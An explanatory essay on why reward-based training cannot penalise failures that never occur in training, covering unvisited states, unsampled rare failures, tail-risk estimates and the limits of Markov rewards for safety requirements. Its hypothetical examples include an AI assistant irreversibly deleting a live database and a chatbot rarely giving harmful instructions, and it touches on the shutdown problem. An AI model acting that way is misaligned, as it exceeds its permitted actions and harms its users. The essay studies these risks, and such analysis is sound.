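# Can reward-based training discourage failures that never occur during training?

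## What does it mean for a failure never to occur during training?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games and steer robots, and AI companies now use it to shape the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Only behaviour that occurs gets scored, yet a model can complete its training without once committing the failure its developers fear most. It may have had no opportunity to fail, it may have had the opportunity and behaved well, or it may fail so rarely, say once in a million attempts, that training ended before a failure appeared. What scoring can do about such a failure depends on which of these is true and on what "discourage" means.

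### The loop of reward-based training

The standard vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. An agent (the learner) interacts in steps with an environment (everything else). At each step the agent is in a state, which is the situation as the agent can observe it, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low, and its actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and -3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

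The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines this as a function that gives, for each state, the probability of each possible action. In current systems the function is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters. One complete sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a stretch of interaction with a natural end, such as one game or one delivery, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, sometimes with later rewards discounted so that they count for less. Chance enters both through the policy and through the environment, so one policy can produce many trajectories. What training tries to raise is the average over them, the expected return:

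*J*(π) = Σ *P*(τ | π) · *R*(τ)

Here π is the policy, the sum runs over all trajectories τ, *R*(τ) is the return of a trajectory, and *P*(τ | π) is the probability that the policy produces that trajectory in the training environment. These probabilities change if the same policy runs in a different environment.

For a realistic task nobody can compute that sum, so training works from samples. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes, a scoring rule gives each episode a return, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actions in better-than-average episodes more likely and those in worse-than-average episodes less likely. The process then repeats with the new policy. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version, GRPO, in which the model attempts the same problem several times and each attempt is weighted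 by its reward minus the group's average. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all four earn 0, or all four earn 1, every weight is zero and the group's rewards don't change the policy.

The practical handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all, so every attempt in a group got the same score. If every attempt had scored perfectly, the algorithm would have had just as little to learn from. That case is more worrying for safety because it looks like success.

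The terms of reinforcement learning translate fairly directly to language models, as the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning Motivation & Math* shows (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode runs from one prompt to one finished answer. Many implementations treat the whole answer as a single action. The reward comes at the end, either from a verifier, such as a program that runs the model's code against tests, or from a reward model, a network that predicts how good people or other AI systems would judge the answer to be. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) explains that developers use reward models because a complex domain may have infinitely many states, and nobody can write down a reward for each. Usually, people choose between pairs of trajectories, and an algorithm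 fits a reward function under which those choices were probable. Training also commonly includes a penalty for drifting too far from the initial model, according to a book chapter published by Manning.

### Three ways for a failure not to happen

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system in which every database is a disposable dummy. A customer then connects the assistant to a live database that holds the only copy of its sales records. Nothing in training resembled a situation in which a delete command is irreversible. Such a situation is an unvisited state, meaning that it has probability zero under the policy and the training environment together. The policy matters because it can also leave states unvisited that the environment contains. If the assistant never opens a certain menu, it never reaches the situations behind that menu,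 even though they exist in the sandbox.

A failure can also be absent from training because the model never tries the bad action, even though it often has the chance. For example, an email assistant might be able to forward messages to the entire company during training, yet handle thousands of confidential messages without ever doing so. As the textbook's *Introduction* explains, a reinforcement learner isn't told which actions to take and has to find out which ones earn reward by trying them. An action the assistant never tries never gets a bad score, so bad scores for forwarding messages can't have produced its restraint.

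With language models, "never" in that last example nearly always means "with a tiny probability". The network gives every token in its vocabulary a positive probability, so unless the sampling software excludes unlikely tokens, the bad action remains possible. The failure is then unsampled, meaning that it could have happened in training but appears in none of the collected episodes. If a chatbot gives out instructions for a poison gas in a fraction *p* of episodes, and training collects *n* independent episodes, the chance of seeing no such answer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). If *p* is one in a million and *n* is 100,000, that chance is about 90 percent.

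Failures that never occurred during training can then appear in deployment. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure occurs about once a day on average. The researchers also measured how much a small sample can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get around the safety training. When they took only the single most probable reply from one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful reply. A grading model decided what counted as harmful, and over 10,000 draws even rare grading mistakes can inflate the figure, so the exact number may be unreliable. The experiment tested finished models,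 but the same arithmetic applies to episodes collected in training.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for safety tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A test can miss a failure because deployment queries differ in kind from test queries, or merely because there are far more of them. A typical test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployment has billions a day. Running more episodes of the same kind will eventually produce an unsampled failure, but it will never reach an unvisited state. However, Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that failures too rare to sample can become much more likely when conditions change, so showing that a failure is rare in training does not show that it will be rare elsewhere.

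### When one failure is too many

For many products, none of this is alarming. If a shopping assistant meets an unfamiliar brand and recommends the wrong shoe size, the customer returns the shoes, and the company adds the case to its training data and retrains the assistant. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, call such settings low-stakes because no single action is catastrophic and the goal is good average performance. In high-stakes settings, catastrophic outcomes are possible, so the worst case is what matters. Ziegler, who led this work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, credits the distinction to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

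The difference is whether developers can retrain the model before its failures do serious damage. When stakes are low, the model can keep meeting new situations and handle each one badly for a while, because developers can collect the new episodes, score them and retrain while the total damage is still small. An unvisited state is then a temporary gap in the data. When stakes are high, the first episode that could teach the model to avoid a failure is itself a serious accident, so retraining comes too late to prevent the harm.

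Better scoring does not remove the difficulty. Ziegler asks what would remain if developers had a training signal that assigned the right reward to everything that happened in training, and his answer is that a system could still behave perfectly throughout and then fail. One might reply that the developers could go on applying that perfect check to every action in use. But the check may be very expensive, he says, perhaps involving many runs of the AI system or many human consultants, so the model itself has to be right every time, or very close to it. (Redwood's proposal was adversarial training, a deliberate search for inputs on which the model fails, which then go into its training.)

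Maximising average performance, as training typically does, can also fail to control very rare disasters. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never propose anything on the order of a doomsday device. If such proposals are rare enough, billions of sampled projects may not contain one. Expected return counts a rare disaster only in proportion to its probability. A loss of 1000 with a one-in-a-million chance lowers the average by a thousandth of a point, and a slightly faster way of doing the ordinary work makes up for that.

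### A robot and a laboratory door

For example, suppose a delivery robot can take a long route, for a return of 8, or a short route past a laboratory, for a return of 10. During training, the laboratory door is always shut. Once the robot is in use, the door is open on a short-route trip with probability *q*. When the door is open, the robot can either wait for someone to close it, for a return of 5, or enter and ruin an experiment, for a return of −1000.

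| Policy | Route | What it does at an open door | Return in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | Never reaches the door | 8 |
| Short-and-wait | Short | Waits | 10 |
| Short-and-enter | Short | Enters | 10 |

Nothing varies from one training trip to the next, so these returns are also the expected returns. Short-and-wait and short-and-enter earn the same return because they do the same thing on every training trip.

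The open door is an unvisited state. If the door had been open on some training trips and the robot had waited each time, entering would instead be an untried action. If the robot entered one open door in a million on average, and training had included ten thousand open doors, entering would most likely have gone unsampled.

### Objective, signal and generalisation

Training could discourage the robot from entering the laboratory in three senses. The objective discourages entering if a policy that enters has a lower expected return than an otherwise identical one that waits. The signal discourages it if the updates computed from the collected episodes make entering less likely. The third sense is about generalisation, meaning whether the trained robot will stay out when it comes to an open door. These senses are easy to confuse, and training can discourage entering in some of them and not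 in others.

In a variant of the story, the long route is closed and the door is open on every training trip. A robot that enters once in 100,000 trips has an expected return about 0.01 below that of a robot that always waits, so the objective ranks it lower. But there is about a 90 percent chance that it never enters during 10,000 training trips. If it never does, every trip scores 5, and there is no difference in score for an update to respond to.

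Reward-based training can even push a model away from the behaviour that would earn the most reward. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but in some worlds only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer maximises expected reward. When the models' initial training data showed that switch in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. Because the key kept earning rewards, training removed between a quarter and a half of the little probability the models had given to the hammer. The models lacked experience, since 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch when given four to eight times the budget. Although the experiment concerns a good action that goes unrewarded, the same update rule applies to bad actions that go unpunished.

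Training can also change a model's behaviour at a decision where the relevant action was never scored. One run of the same study is a clear example. The model never tried the hammer on one kind of obstacle, yet its probability of switching tools on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned from the other obstacles to change tools after a failure. The change happened to be the one the experimenters wanted. These were very small models in a toy world with closely parallel puzzles, where one would expect habits to carry over easily.

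A perfect training record also leaves open how an agent will behave in situations it did not meet in training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out an argument by Krakovna and Kramar that starts from this point. An agent visits only some states in training, and more than one reward function can lead to optimal behaviour in those states. The argument then assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these functions. This is a strong assumption, and the puzzle runs give some reason to doubt it, because the learning method carried one habit across all the obstacles, which suggests that its results are not random. Even without the assumption, a perfect record is compatible with different behaviour outside training. Short-and-wait and short-and-enter both have perfect training records, so the records do not determine which the robot has learned.

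## Does the training objective rank policies that differ only where training never goes?

The training objective does not rank such policies if "never" means with probability zero. Two policies that behave identically in every situation that occurs during training have the same expected return, whatever the reward function and however large the penalty for the failure. This is easy to prove, but it is harder to say how worrying it is, because some decision theorists treat indifference between such policies as a condition of rationality, and a slightly stricter definition of the best policy removes it.

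### Expected return as a count of visits

The formula in the previous section added up trajectories. If the reward is Markov, meaning that each step's reward depends only on the current state and action and not on what happened earlier, one can add up the same quantity state by state:

*J*(π) = Σ *d*(*s*, *a* | π) · *r*(*s*, *a*)

The sum runs over all pairs of a state *s* and an action *a*, and *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for that pair. The visit frequency *d*(*s*, *a* | π) is the average number of times per episode that the policy π takes action *a* in state *s*. It equals the average number of visits to the state times the probability that the policy picks the action there. Researchers usually call the visit frequency the occupancy measure.

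In tasks that never end, the number of visits could be infinite. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) therefore weight a visit at step *t* by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. The expected return is then the average reward under the resulting visit frequencies, divided by 1 − γ.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that calculating a policy's total reward takes two steps. The first computes the policy's visit frequencies without using the reward. The second multiplies those frequencies by the rewards and adds up the results. A reward can therefore affect the total only in proportion to the visits it applies to.

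The delivery robot that takes the short route never finds the laboratory door open in training, so the pair "open door, enter" contributes 0 × (−1000) = 0 to its expected return. The contribution would still be zero if the company raised the penalty to a million.

### Why no reward can break the tie

The visit formula covers only Markov rewards, so one might hope that a reward based on the whole history of an episode could separate the policies. To see why it can't, it helps to write out the probability of a trajectory:

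*P*(τ | π) = *p*(*s*₀) · π(*a*₀ | *s*₀) · *p*(*s*₁ | *s*₀, *a*₀) · π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) · …

The factors marked *p* belong to the environment and give the probability of each starting state and each next state. The factors marked π belong to the policy and give the probability of each action.

Suppose two policies, π and π′, choose actions with the same probabilities in every state that π can reach in training, but differ in some other state. If a trajectory stays within the states π can reach, every factor in its probability is the same for both policies, so it is equally likely under both.

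Next, consider a trajectory that passes through a state π cannot reach, and look at the first such state on it. The policies agree in every earlier state, so they have the same probability of reaching this one by that path. That probability is zero for π, so it is also zero for π′. The probability of the whole trajectory is this zero multiplied by the probabilities of the later steps, so it is zero under both policies, whatever they would do from that state on.

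Every trajectory therefore has the same probability under both policies, so their expected returns are equal. This holds however the returns are calculated, even if the reward depends on the whole episode and the penalty for failure is any finite number. The usual penalty for drifting away from the initial model doesn't distinguish the policies either, since training calculates it from the actions the model takes along its trajectories, where the two policies match.

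The argument compares whole trajectories, which matters because equal visit frequencies do not guarantee equal distributions of trajectories, as *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) notes. For example, suppose the robot makes two trips a day. One version tosses a coin each morning and takes the same route both times, while another tosses a coin before each trip. Both take the long route half the time on each trip, so no Markov reward separates them. But a bonus of 1 for repeating a route does, because the first version gets it every day and the second on only half of days on average. A reward that depends on history can separate these two versions because they produce different histories, but it can't separate policies that differ only in how they respond to an open door, because no training history contains one.

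The visit frequencies of a policy without memory determine what it does in the states it visits, but not what it would do in other states. A proof in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) relies on the fact that changing a policy only in states it never visits leaves its visit frequencies unchanged. Bergerault and colleagues prove the converse, that two policies with equal visit frequencies visit the same states and act identically in all of them.

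The same holds for the coding assistant from the previous section. Suppose two versions behave identically in the sandbox, but only one checks for a backup before deleting a live database. Any reward the company could give for sandbox episodes would score them equally. This result does not cover unsampled failures, which have a positive probability in training and so lower the expected return.

### The robot's scores

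The tie disappears if the door is open on any training trips. If it is open on a fraction *e* of them, short-and-wait has an expected return of 10 − 5*e* and short-and-enter has 10 − 1010*e*, a gap of 1005*e*.

| Policy | Door never open (training) | Open on 1 trip in 1000 | Open on 1 trip in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Short-and-wait | 10 | 9.995 | 9.95 |
| Short-and-enter | 10 | 8.99 | −0.1 |

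If the last column describes the building where the robot will work, a policy that tied for first in training comes last there by a wide margin.

If *e* is positive, the size of the penalty matters again. Even if a door is open on only one trip in a million, a penalty of a billion would put waiting ahead by about 1000 points.

Breaking the tie doesn't make the whole ranking correct. If the door is open on one training trip in a thousand, the objective correctly ranks waiting above entering. But it also ranks short-and-enter above the long route, which is wrong for a building where the door is open once in a hundred trips. The objective ranks all three policies correctly only if the door is open about as often in training as in the building, or if a larger penalty makes up for the difference.

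### A task that no reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example of the tie. In the paper's setup, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and looks for a reward function that will convey it to a learning agent, Bob. Alice can define the task by listing the policies she finds acceptable. A reward function captures the task if every acceptable policy gets the highest possible expected return from the start state and every other policy gets less.

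The example has two states, left and right, and two actions. Bob starts in the left state, and if he takes action 2 there, he never reaches the right state. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right state. A policy that takes action 2 in both states is unacceptable to her, but it differs from the acceptable one only in the right state, which neither policy reaches. No reward function can therefore make the acceptable policy better than the unacceptable one.

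The paper's reward-design algorithm computes the visit frequencies of each acceptable policy and of every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then searches for rewards that make the acceptable policies score higher by some margin ε. In Alice's case, the two policies have identical visit frequencies, so they get the same score *x* under any rewards. The requirement becomes *x* + ε ≤ *x*, which no positive margin satisfies, so the algorithm reports that no suitable reward function exists.

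Abel and colleagues spend only a few sentences on this simple example. They find a second one more interesting, in which the problem arises among states that Bob can reach. That is reasonable if Bob will always stay in the same two-state world, but the simple example becomes important if Alice plans to move him to a world where he does reach the right-hand state.

### Is the indifference rational?

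Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, makes this indifference a condition of rationality. He proposes seven axioms for a rational planner's preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Axiom 5, the "irrelevance of unrealizable actions", requires the planner to be indifferent between two policies that generate identical random processes from the same starting state. Pitis shows that the ordinary expected discounted return of reinforcement learning satisfies all seven axioms, and he considers this obvious for Axiom 5.

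The axiom is easy to defend because a plan for circumstances that can't arise has no effect on what happens, so giving up even a little for a better plan would be a waste.

However, whether circumstances can arise depends on the environment. In the training corridor, short-and-wait and short-and-enter generate identical processes, so someone who cared only about that corridor should be indifferent between them. The robot's makers care about the customer's building, where the door sometimes opens and the processes differ, so their preference for the robot that waits doesn't violate Axiom 5. The axiom supports the objective's ranking of policies for the training environment, but it gives no reason to use that ranking for any other environment.

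*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same indifference from a different starting point. It defines goals as preferences over histories, which are records of what the agent observed and did. It then assumes that any preference between two policies in an environment depends only on the distributions of histories they produce there. Alice's task violates this assumption because she prefers one of two policies with identical distributions. The paper describes such cases as preferences about "impossible outcomes".

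Their definition of a goal doesn't refer to an environment, so the robot's makers can prefer a history in which the robot waits at an open door to one in which it enters. A reward of 5 for waiting and −1000 for entering correctly expresses that preference, but it has no effect in training because the training environment produces neither history. The reward function is therefore not at fault, and rewriting it won't help.

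### What a penalty still does in visited states

A penalty can still discourage an action that the trained policy never takes. Suppose again that the long route is closed and the door is open on every training trip. A robot that waits earns 5, and one that enters earns −1000. The best policy never enters, so it never incurs the penalty, but it is the best policy because of the penalty. If entering carried no penalty and the robot earned 10 for getting past the door quickly, the best policy would be to enter.

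"Open door, enter" has a visit frequency of 0 for the policy that waits and 1 for the policy that enters, so the penalty affects how the objective ranks them. The same applies to the email assistant that has thousands of chances to forward confidential messages. If the scoring rule penalizes forwarding them, the objective ranks an assistant that does so below one that doesn't, even if nobody ever sees an assistant do it.

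A penalty can also cause a state to go unvisited. If the long route is reopened and the door is open on every trip, the long route earns 8, short-and-wait earns 5 and short-and-enter earns −1000, so the best policy takes the long route and never reaches the door. But a policy assigns actions to all states, so there are two long-route policies, one that would wait at the door and one that would enter. Both earn 8, so training rewards the robot for avoiding the door but doesn't favor waiting over entering. If the cleaners later block the long corridor and the robot has to go past the laboratory, the policy that enters will earn 1005 points less than the one that waits.

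### Optimality at every state

So far, the comparison has used start-state value, the expected return from the beginning of an episode. This is how Abel and colleagues judge whether a reward function captures a task. Pitis defines an optimal policy more strictly, as one that is at least as good as any other policy from every state. For ordinary reinforcement learning problems, this is equivalent to a condition known as the Bellman optimality equation:

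*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ · E *V*(*s*′) ], for every state *s*

*V*(*s*) is the expected return from state *s*, and E *V*(*s*′) is the average value of the next state. The policy must choose an action that achieves the maximum in every state, including states it never visits.

This requirement does rank the actions at the open door. Waiting there has a value of 5 and entering has a value of −1000, so only a policy that waits satisfies the equation. Short-and-enter has an optimal start-state value in training but fails this stricter requirement.

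A programmer with a complete model of the problem (every state, every reward and the probability of every transition) can solve the equations for every state, and the resulting policy will wait at a door that it may never see open. Training from episodes provides no such model. It covers only the states that the policy reaches from the environment's starting states, so it never solves the equation for the open door.

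One way to make the objective rank these policies is to start episodes in every state with some positive probability. Bergerault and colleagues do this in one of their examples, where choosing the starting state uniformly guarantees that every policy visits every state. For the robot, some training trips would begin in front of an open door. The average return from the start would then differ between a policy that waits and one that enters. But this works only if someone has thought of an open door and can build one.

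### How game theory fills the gap

Game theorists met the same difficulty in the 1960s. A strategy in a game is a plan for every situation, including situations that the players' own choices prevent. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy if the others keep theirs. This condition puts almost no restriction on plans for situations that never arise, because changing such a plan doesn't affect the player's payoff.

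*Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) illustrates the problem with a game of entry deterrence. In a simple version with made-up payoffs, an established firm earns 10 if a rival stays out of its market. If the rival enters, the firm can start a price war, which leaves it with 1 and the rival with −2, or share the market, which gives each of them 5. It is a Nash equilibrium for the firm to plan a price war in response to entry and for the rival to stay out. The rival would lose money by entering, and the plan doesn't reduce the firm's earnings because the firm never has to carry it out. But if the rival did enter, the firm would earn more by sharing the market.

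Reinhard Selten's first solution was to require equilibrium behaviour in every subgame, whether or not play reaches it. A subgame is a part of the game that could be played as a game in its own right. The price war does not meet this requirement. In a problem with one decision-maker and fully observable states, such as the robot's, the requirement means that the policy must be optimal at every state.

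In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) concluded that his earlier concept did not remove all the difficulties with unreached parts of a game. He renamed it "subgame perfect" and introduced a stricter one. He also observed that a game's normal form, which lists only the payoffs for each combination of complete strategies, does not show whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect. Similarly, a list of training returns does not distinguish short-and-wait from short-and-enter, because both have a return of 10.

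Situations that training never reaches matter in games because other players can bring them about. Bergerault and colleagues study agents that learn by imitating expert players rather than from reward. In one of their examples, a learner matches the experts' visit frequencies exactly but is still badly exploitable. An opponent deviates from expected play, leads the learner into a state the experts never visited, and gains from what the learner does there. The opponent's possible gain grows in proportion to the effective length of the game, 1/(1 − γ). If the experts had visited every state, exact matching would have reproduced their equilibrium, and the opponent could not have gained by deviating.

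### A small tremble

Selten's stricter concept assumes that players make mistakes. Luo, Qian and Sun, in *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium*, describe a "trembling hand", in which players may choose any of their unintended strategies with small probabilities. Every situation that some sequence of moves could produce then has a positive probability, so a bad plan for it lowers the player's expected payoff. Selten's concept keeps the strategies that remain best replies as the probability of a mistake shrinks towards zero.

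For the robot, trembles break the tie between waiting and entering only if they occur in the environment. In the original story, the door is always shut during training. If the robot slips with probability ε, it sometimes takes the wrong route, but none of its mistakes can open the door, so the tie remains. If the door instead opens on a fraction ε of training trips, waiting scores 1005ε higher than entering on average, and it scores higher for any ε above zero.

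In the variant where the door is always open and the best policy takes the long route, the robot's own mistakes are enough for the training objective to rank the two versions. If the robot strays onto the short route with probability ε, the version that would wait earns 8 − 3ε and the version that would enter earns 8 − 1008ε. At ε = 0.001, these are 7.997 and 6.992. Random exploration can therefore reach situations that training missed because of the robot's own policy, but not situations that the training environment's design rules out.

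A tremble of fixed size can change which policy is best, as well as break ties. Suppose the door is open on a tenth of trips, and a robot that intends to wait enters by mistake 2 percent of the time. Short-and-wait would earn 9.5 without mistakes but earns about 7.5 with them, so the long route becomes the better choice. That choice may be right for an unreliable robot, but it doesn't show how a reliable robot should behave at the door.

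### Probability zero without impossibility

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, trace the problem to standard expected utility theory, which ranks all actions equally given an event of probability zero. A decision-maker may therefore choose a weakly dominated action, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Short-and-enter is an example, because it does as well as short-and-wait when the door is shut and worse when it is open.

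Their solution gives the decision-maker a sequence of probability distributions instead of one. For a die, the first distribution gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6. The second covers the possibility that the die comes to rest on an edge, with 1/12 for each of the twelve edges. The decision-maker compares two bets by their expected utility under the first distribution and consults the second only if they tie. Landing on an edge is then infinitely less likely than landing on a face, without being impossible. (The companion paper, *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (1991), applies such beliefs to refinements of Nash equilibrium.)

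*Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern, 2018) compares this approach with two others. One gives events like the edge landing an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The other takes conditional probability as the basic notion. Ordinarily, the probability of an accident given an open door is the probability of both divided by the probability of an open door, which is 0/0 if the door never opens. If we specify conditional probabilities directly, an accident can have a probability given an open door even though the door has no chance of being open.

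For the robot, the first distribution can describe trips with the door shut and the second trips with it open. Short-and-wait then scores 10 and 5, short-and-enter scores 10 and −1000, and the long route scores 8 and 8. Waiting correctly ranks above entering, but entering still ranks above the long route, because 10 is more than 8 and the second score only breaks ties. If a robot that enters could also save a few seconds on ordinary trips and earn 10.01, it would rank first, however large the penalty at the open door. A company that is seriously worried about the open door has to give it an ordinary positive probability, so that a large enough penalty can outweigh a small gain in speed.

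## Which safety requirements can no Markov reward state?

No Markov reward can express certain safety requirements, even if every relevant situation occurs in training. These include requirements that connect actions at different times, limits on average harm, absolute prohibitions, and requirements about what an agent is able to do. A reward that depends on the whole history can express some but not all of them.

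Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, put forward in 2004, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. If that were always true, every safety requirement would have a matching reward, and the designer would only have to find it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the hypothesis as a way of organising one's thinking rather than a doctrine, and warns that writing a goal as a reward implicitly restricts what the goal can be.

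### Three ways to define a task

In the previous section, Alice gave Bob a task by listing the policies she found acceptable. To test the hypothesis more widely, Abel and colleagues also let her rank policies. She might call a few excellent, some good and some off limits, and be indifferent about the rest. She can also rank trajectories of a fixed length, for example to ask Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty. A reward function expresses a ranking of policies if their expected returns from the start fall in the same order, and a ranking of trajectories if their returns do.

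Their main theorem is that for each of these three kinds of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples is an instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid. Four policies satisfy this instruction, one for each direction, but any reward that makes all four optimal also makes some policies that turn corners optimal.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the theorem slightly too strongly, as if every finite environment contained a task that no Markov reward can express. In an environment with one state and two actions, Alice can accept the first action, the second or both, and a simple reward expresses each of these choices.

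### Exactly one unlocked door

The theorem's central example has the structure of an "exclusive or" (XOR). In one possible safety version, a robot passes a building's front door and then its back door at night, and it can lock each door or leave it unlocked. The owner wants exactly one door unlocked, so that staff can escape a fire and the guard has only one entrance to watch.

Let locking a door earn 0, leaving the front door unlocked earn *x*, and leaving the back door unlocked earn *y*. (Only the difference between the two actions at each door matters, so nothing is lost by setting one of them to 0.)

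| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Lock both | No | 0 |
| Leave only the front unlocked | Yes | *x* |
| Leave only the back unlocked | Yes | *y* |
| Leave both unlocked | No | *x* + *y* |

The two acceptable policies must earn the same reward, so *x* = *y*, and leaving both doors unlocked earns 2*x*. Leaving both unlocked is best if *x* is positive, locking both is best if *x* is negative, and all four policies tie if *x* is zero. So no value of *x* makes the two acceptable policies the only optimal ones.

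The owner could relax the standard by letting the two acceptable policies earn different amounts, provided that both earn more than the other two. That also fails, because the two acceptable returns add up to *x* + *y*, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues also prove that Alice can't make a Markov reward express the XOR task by changing the discount factor or how states follow one another.

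When the robot reaches the back door, its state is only "at the back door". Whether it should lock that door depends on what it did at the front door, and a Markov reward can't depend on that.

The relaxed standard does help with a plain prohibition. Suppose the owner minds only if both doors are unlocked. No Markov reward makes the other three policies exactly equal and this one worse, because making those three equal requires *x* = *y* = 0, which makes all four equal. A reward of −1 for each unlocked door gives returns of 0, −1, −1 and −2, so the forbidden policy comes last, but this reward also discourages leaving a single door unlocked, which the owner never objected to.

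### Finding a reward, or finding that there is none

The reward-design algorithm from the previous section works by solving a linear program, a problem in which one looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities and make some quantity as large as possible. Here the unknown numbers are the rewards, and the quantity is the margin ε by which the acceptable policies beat their neighbours, the unacceptable policies one action away. For the doors, the conditions are

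*x* = *y*,  *x* + *y* + ε ≤ *x*,  0 + ε ≤ *x*

The second condition means that ε is at most −*y*, and the third means that it is at most *x*. Because *x* and *y* are equal, ε can't be positive, so the program reports that no reward exists.

Comparing neighbours is enough because, under any reward, a series of improvements that each change the action in one state can turn any policy into an optimal one. If an unacceptable policy were optimal, the path to it from an acceptable policy would have to pass through a neighbour, which is impossible because the program makes every neighbour score lower.

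The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards can be any numbers. If Alice can use only a fixed, finite set of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method. Either way, she needs a complete model of the environment, because the program starts from visit frequencies.

Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by running the program on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. Their standard environment had four states, three actions and random transitions, and they varied six features of the environment or the task. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. Sets were less likely to have one if they were larger or if their policies differed more from each other. The researchers warn that these trends may be specific to their environments. The experiment shows that the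 XOR task is not an isolated case, but it doesn't show how often real safety requirements have no matching reward, because randomly chosen sets of policies don't look much like the requirements a safety team would write.

A Markov reward can convey a good deal of caution, as long as the caution consists of taking particular actions in particular states. In a second experiment, an agent moves around a small grid with a goal and a fire, and slips sideways on 35 percent of its moves. Alice accepts two extremely cautious policies. Under both, an agent next to the fire steers in a safe direction and relies on a slip to carry it forward. The program found a reward for this task, and a standard learning algorithm trained on that reward soon matched one of the two policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the algorithm settled on slightly different behaviour.

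### Limits on harm and aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, extend the analysis from single counterexamples to whole classes of tasks. They define a task as a ranking of all policies. They argue that training on a complex problem rarely finds the best policy, so a reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

Their first class consists of tasks with several objectives, such as delivering parcels and not breaking things. They prove that if a Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on several objectives, then a fixed weighted sum of those objectives reproduces it too. (The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group.) Many natural safety requirements are not weighted sums. For example, the owner of a delivery robot with three settings might allow an average of at most one breakage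 a day.

| Setting | Parcels per day | Breakages per day |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 0 |
| Normal | 6 | 1 |
| Fast | 20 | 1.1 |

The owner wants as many parcels as the limit allows, so the right ranking is normal, careful, fast. Suppose the reward is 1 per parcel minus a penalty *w* per breakage. Normal beats careful only if *w* is below 1, but careful beats fast only if *w* is above about 13.6, so no *w* gives the right ranking. No *w* even puts normal first, because normal beats fast only if *w* is above 140.

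Skalse and Abate show that, with some exceptions, no Markov reward can express three other ways of combining objectives either. One puts safety strictly first and uses speed only to break ties. Another judges a policy by its worst objective, and the third counts how many targets a policy meets. For these three and the earlier case, the exceptions are degenerate, such as when every policy stays within the limit anyway.

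Their second class is about risk. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a concave utility function, under which each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards have no equivalent of such a function. If two Markov rewards put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

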